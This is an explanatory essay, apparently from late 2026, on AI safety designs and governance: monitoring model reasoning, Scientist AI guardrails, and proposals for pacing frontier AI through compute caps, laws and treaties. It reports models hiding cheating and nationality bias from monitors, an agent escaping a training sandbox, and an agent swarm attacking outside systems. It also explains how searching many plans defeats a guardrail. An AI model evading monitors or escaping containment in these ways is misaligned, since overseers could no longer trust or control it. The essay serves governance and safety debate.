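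Readable reasoning lets people see a model's plan before the model carries it out, though it doesn't make the model less agentic. It helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can make it less accurate. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. In MONA's loan experiment, a summary of a Welsh teacher's finances was favourable and cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary became negative and cited her very little disposable income. The model then approved or rejected applications based partly on the summary's tone, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this.

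However, the monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Developers could therefore end up with misleading reasoning even if they never train against a monitor.

### Aguirre's limit on combining abilities

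Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced technology, proposes a limit on whole systems instead of a training method. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, and proposes enforcing this through limits on computing power and stricter liability.

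Many useful systems would stay within the limit. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable but narrow, and it takes no actions. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one job. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject can be general and intelligent without much autonomy. Scientist AI and many of Drexler's specialised services would also stay within the limit. Leading agents such as Claude Fable 5.2 come close to combining autonomy, generality and intelligence.

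The proposal's weak point is that some of the three properties are easier to add than others. Making a narrow model general takes new data and extensive training, while making a general model more autonomous may take only a change in a scaffold's settings. A company that gave up autonomy would therefore need only a software update to reach the combination Aguirre wants to prevent, whereas one that gave up generality would have to train a new model. This makes giving up generality safer, but it costs more because companies now sell one general model for thousands of jobs.

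### Whether prediction can stay separate from action

Critics doubt that a very capable predictor would remain only a predictor. They argue that to forecast what a skilled fraudster will do next, a system has to work out a good fraud, so it must be able to scheme. Bengio and colleagues accept that it would have this ability but reply that modelling a plan is different from choosing one, just as a detective can work out a burglar's next target without wanting to rob it.

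This reply is convincing if the Predictor reports what it has worked out, but that is hard to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the system considers most probable. Developers can reward truthful answers during training wherever they know the right answer, but a system trained this way may still answer dishonestly in situations unlike its training. The most important questions for a guardrail, such as whether a new kind of plan would cause a disaster, mostly arise in such situations.

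Bengio's team partly addresses this with an extra component, the Explainer, which generates plain-language statements that bear on a question. The Predictor gives each statement a probability that feeds into the final answer. A false reassurance would then need a consistent chain of false steps, and training penalises inconsistencies. The team acknowledges that the network could contain beliefs that are never put into words.

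A user could also build an agent around an honest Predictor with very little code. The program would have a language model suggest 100 plans, use the Predictor to estimate each plan's chance of success, carry out the most promising one, add the results to the context and repeat. Even if only 5% of suggested plans were good, the list would contain at least one good plan more than 99% of the time. Bengio and colleagues described this risk in 2025, noting that a user could build such an agent intentionally or inadvertently.

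Proponents of Scientist AI propose using a second copy of it as a guardrail on the first, along with security measures and laws. They can also point out that an agent built on Scientist AI would have its goal written in the scaffold, where people can read it, so the main danger would be misuse by its owner rather than a hidden goal in the model. That would be an improvement on an agent whose goals nobody can inspect. But "non-agentic" would then describe only the model, not the whole system, and LawZero is researching agentic extensions.

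Searching through many plans also makes the guardrail more likely to approve a harmful one. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. It would almost certainly block a single harmful plan, but a scaffold that searched through 10,000 of them would find about ten that passed. This could happen without anyone intending harm if the most effective plans for a task are often harmful. A guardrail's accuracy on ordinary actions could therefore greatly overstate how reliably it would block harmful plans from a strong planner.

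### Whether a safer design helps if others build agents

Even a perfect Predictor would not stop other companies from building agents, which customers want because they finish the work. Bengio's main reply is that companies could still use Scientist AI to check the agents they already have. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats it as one of several partly independent layers of control. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for instance, the Predictor could forecast the consequences while other software tested the patch. Bengio's team adds that governments might agree more easily on limits for agents if they could get many of the benefits of AI more safely.

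Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is the more practical of these replies, but the version that could be ready soon would lack the training on which the safety argument depends. The team says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. LawZero started with $40 million from donors, while leading AI companies spend billions, so it is unlikely to train a Predictor from scratch that matches their best agents in the next few years. The 2025 plan is therefore to fine-tune an existing leading model as a guardrail first, and to train one from scratch later. The fine-tuned model would keep whatever tendencies the original picked up from imitating people and from reinforcement learning.

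A guardrail from LawZero could still be useful, since ordinary guardrails, such as the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's tests of computer use, already help. But it would have to do better than these to justify its cost, and LawZero has not yet published a comparison.

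## Means of steering: funding, company policy, law and treaties

Safer designs change the course of AI research only if someone funds them and someone restrains the agents they compete with. A funder or a company can act alone, but a legislature has to pass a law, and rival governments have to agree to a treaty. In general, measures that need wider agreement could also slow research more.

| Means | What it changes | Who must agree | How others can check | Position in December 2026 |
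|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Direction | One funder | Grant reports | Tens of millions of pounds in Britain |
| Publication choices | Pace, slightly | One company | Hardly at all | Companies differ |
| Company policy | Pace at that company | Its managers | Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have each paused some work |
| Agreement among companies | So far, only internal oversight | Rival companies | Audits | White House Accord signed |
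| State, national and EU law | Mostly disclosure and conditions of release | A legislature | Regulators | In force in California and the EU, in New York from January |
| Treaty | Pace and direction | At least the United States and China | Chip tracking and inspections | Proposals only |

### Research funding and publication

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an agent's actions against a mathematical model of the world. Yoshua Bengio became the programme's scientific director in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had about £27 million by February 2026.

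Together the two programmes come to roughly $115 million. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). At that rate, $115 million would cover little more than two days of Anthropic's computing.

Small grants can't outbid the companies, but they can build up a field that companies neglect. Funders can't make anyone adopt the results, and some of the results may make agents more capable, as RLHF did. Leading AI companies don't need public grants, so funders lack the leverage they had over gene-splicing biologists in the 1970s.

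A company can also slow its rivals a little by keeping its methods secret, but the delay is much longer if the whole field does the same. Suppose five rivals would each take 20 months on average to find the same idea, working independently and with the same chance of success every month. The first will find it after about four months. If it publishes, the others have the idea too, whereas if all five keep their findings secret, each still needs 20 months on average.

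But outsiders need some of the same information to judge how fast AI is advancing. While Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), even though competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands. He considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify giving competitors this information.

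### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities rise, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

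Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had been persuaded by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone well enough to be worth studying. He now expects that an extra year or two, spent on studying current models, could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Christiano's reason for valuing a later day of delay more than an earlier one. The plan has three parts, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

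- embedded evaluators: each leading company gives an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, so that it can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models
- coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult
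- global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance

Only the first part was within Anthropic's power, and Anthropic committed to it alone. At the end of November, Amodei added five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are large, and that authoritarian states must not develop it first.

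The table separates what Amodei asks of lawmakers from what Anthropic already does. Most of the details come from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter.

| Principle | What the law would require of companies at or near the frontier | What Anthropic has done by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports, with redactions |
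| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's for outside evaluators | Begun working with such evaluators |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one | A wait of 14 days |
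| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest |

Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI. Anthropic's self-imposed speed limit covers only research aimed at making models more capable, so safety and security staff can use a new model immediately. This is a small example of differential development. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, where dozens had already moved.

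A longer wait slows research much more. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 70 days, about the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If the company must keep using older models during the wait, it loses about 7% of its research progress with a 14-day wait, 29% with a 60-day wait and 40% with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's experiment can show that a wait is workable, but it slows the company much less than Amodei wants the law to slow everyone.

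The strongest proposal would give an agency the power to block training. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a federal bill would still need the President's signature. Amodei wants any such law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

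### Objections to letting the leaders set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide how it should be run. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. It also criticises Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whose findings matter because the government can impose serious penalties.

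Amodei's November principles address the point about penalties, at least on paper, by giving an agency power over training, but Anthropic's voluntary steps do not. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can end them when it likes, and evaluators can report only what it lets them publish.

A slowdown might also suit the leading companies. Models have advanced faster than the businesses around them, and Thompson (*Frontier Overhangs*, 2026) argues that the leaders would benefit from time for their businesses to catch up, however sincere they are about wanting a slowdown. Whether a slowdown would entrench them depends on the rule. A limit on the most capable models holds back leaders more than followers. Mandatory audits and evaluators could entrench the leaders if a smaller company had to pay for them just as it was catching up, which is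 a reason to apply them only near the frontier.

Others find the plan too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will get others to match them. Mowshowitz replies that it also makes them race faster to superintelligence, and that a company could set a good example from second place. The example may also be too vague to copy. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht complains that nobody knows how pacing would work, which lets supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

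### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's leaders now also say that AI should have limits. In early September Pachocki called for the industry to slow down, on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for every human working day (*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin, 2026). In November he proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, as a common yardstick:

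perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ ]

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of the perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If that is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 2.7, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.69 would be equivalent to a choice between two.

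KIberblick reports that Pachocki wants to tie binding limits for all the large companies to perplexity. Its clear advantage over counting compute is that it also reflects better algorithms. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point and notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. But perplexity measures pretraining, and much of agents' ability comes from later reinforcement learning on long tasks, so two models with the same score could differ greatly as agents. Companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, and on how to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

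On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They ask for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that ignored it. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment on OpenAI's essay, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

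That criticism is fair about OpenAI's proposal but too harsh about its conduct. OpenAI disclosed that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. So it has stopped work at least once without a rule requiring it to, though the proposal would not require it or anyone else to do so again.

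### The White House Accord and antitrust law

On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. For now, the accord creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

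These commitments cover how companies supervise their work, but let the companies decide its speed and direction. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei views the Accord more favorably and credits it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Companies would have trouble agreeing among themselves to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a court could treat an agreement to delay better models as such a restriction. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" for this reason. A company may still slow down alone and announce it, hoping others follow. But an enforceable limit shared by rivals would probably need a law that either imposed it or let the companies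 agree on it.

### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November article in The Paypers. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

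The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

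None of these laws sets a direction for research. The EU's Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. SB 53 comes closer, because it requires the largest developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also started the planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support safety research if the state funds it. A company that managed and disclosed the risks could obey all three laws and still train the same kind of agents as quickly as it does now. The laws could still affect the pace indirectly, since a company that can't sell a model in Europe earns less money to spend on the next one.

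### How a limit on research compute would work

A limit on compute would directly affect the pace of AI development. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would start by making companies' use of compute visible. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a system in which a company logs every job on its chips, recording its hours, chip type and purpose. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip, and classifies each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. It then publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them. A limit would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities, at about 20% in the paper's example.

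| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Going from 66% to 15% divides capabilities compute by 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 3.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example about reinforcement learning, capabilities compute would return to its old level after about 14 months and keep growing. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

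Such a cap partly answers the complaint about lost benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delay would mean more people suffer or die from diseases that AI could have cured. But in the example, the compute available to customers more than doubles, so people would get more use from existing models while they waited for better ones. However, if customers paid for that extra capacity, the company would also have more money to buy chips later.

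Deciding what counts as capabilities research is difficult because some work, such as stopping agents from cheating on tests, makes them both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much rather than too little, since companies would relabel their work to get around any limit. Counting everything would be simplest, but would leave companies no reason to favour safety research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, likewise warn that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes and that a bad standard could discourage companies from reducing risks.

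Hidden research is the other main problem. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could defeat almost any limit by doing forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. It could also get around Amodei's waiting period by secretly running its new model on such chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the website *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance, so the limit would still restrict it, but much more loosely.

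Parekh reports that Amodei considered a compute limit in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. Thresholds are closer to what people fear but harder to enforce, since capability tests go out of date quickly and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Auditors can count chips without solving either problem. A law could use thresholds to decide when a company must slow down, and compute audits to check that it has.

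### Whether America can slow down while China does not

If the United States limited its AI companies and China did not, China might overtake it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage worth more than a few months' lead in research. If China used two thirds of its compute on capabilities and American companies were limited to using 15% of theirs, the Americans would still use about twice as much as China.

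Parrack discusses a weakness in that argument. China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If four equal companies shared the 1.35 units, each would have 0.34, half of China's pooled compute. Export controls might also fail, or the United States might misjudge how far ahead it was.

Lifland and colleagues argue, however, that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. That effect is limited by how much China relies on American work. Together, these arguments suggest that the United States could accept a delay of several months while its lead in chips lasts. They offer much less support for an open-ended slowdown by one country.

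Amodei therefore favors both talks with China and tighter controls on the chips it can buy. In his November essay, he welcomes the White House's plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may help contain an accident, but it would not slow research in either country.

### Verifying an international limit

An agreement on pace would need better checks, because each side could gain by cheating. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute is a good thing to check because people can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. In an example from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, governments might verify that a certain set of chips only runs finished models and never trains new ones. Engineers have also proposed security hardware that would let a developer prove how it used its chips without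 revealing its secrets.

The tools for verifying a treaty to stop AI training aren't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that such a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted uses, which would make an agreement much easier to accept.

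### A treaty against premature superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes far beyond pacing. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban's threshold is about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and far below what is used to train any leading model now. Members would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

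Unlike the laws above, the draft also restricts research. It bans work that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, such as more efficient training algorithms or ways to train a model across many small, scattered groups of chips. Without such a ban, the limit on training would gradually become less effective. If training algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations does now, which is probably more than GPT-4 needed.

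This is also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but a few people can work on an algorithm with very little equipment. The draft relies on legal prohibitions, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and intelligence gathering. These measures would probably deter most established scientists, who want to publish and be paid for their work, but might not stop a secret government programme like the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons. The measures would also intrude on scientific freedom far more than counting chips does.

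People would lose far more of AI's benefits under the treaty than under pacing, because the treaty would halt progress in general-purpose AI until it could continue safely, with no fixed end date. Whether that loss is justified depends mainly on how likely a misaligned superintelligence is, and Amodei and the treaty's supporters disagree about that. Scher and colleagues believe their limits would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted them in 2025, but warn that advances in AI could make the limits less effective. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. By December 2026 no government had adopted the draft, and the United States and China had no agreement that limited training or research.
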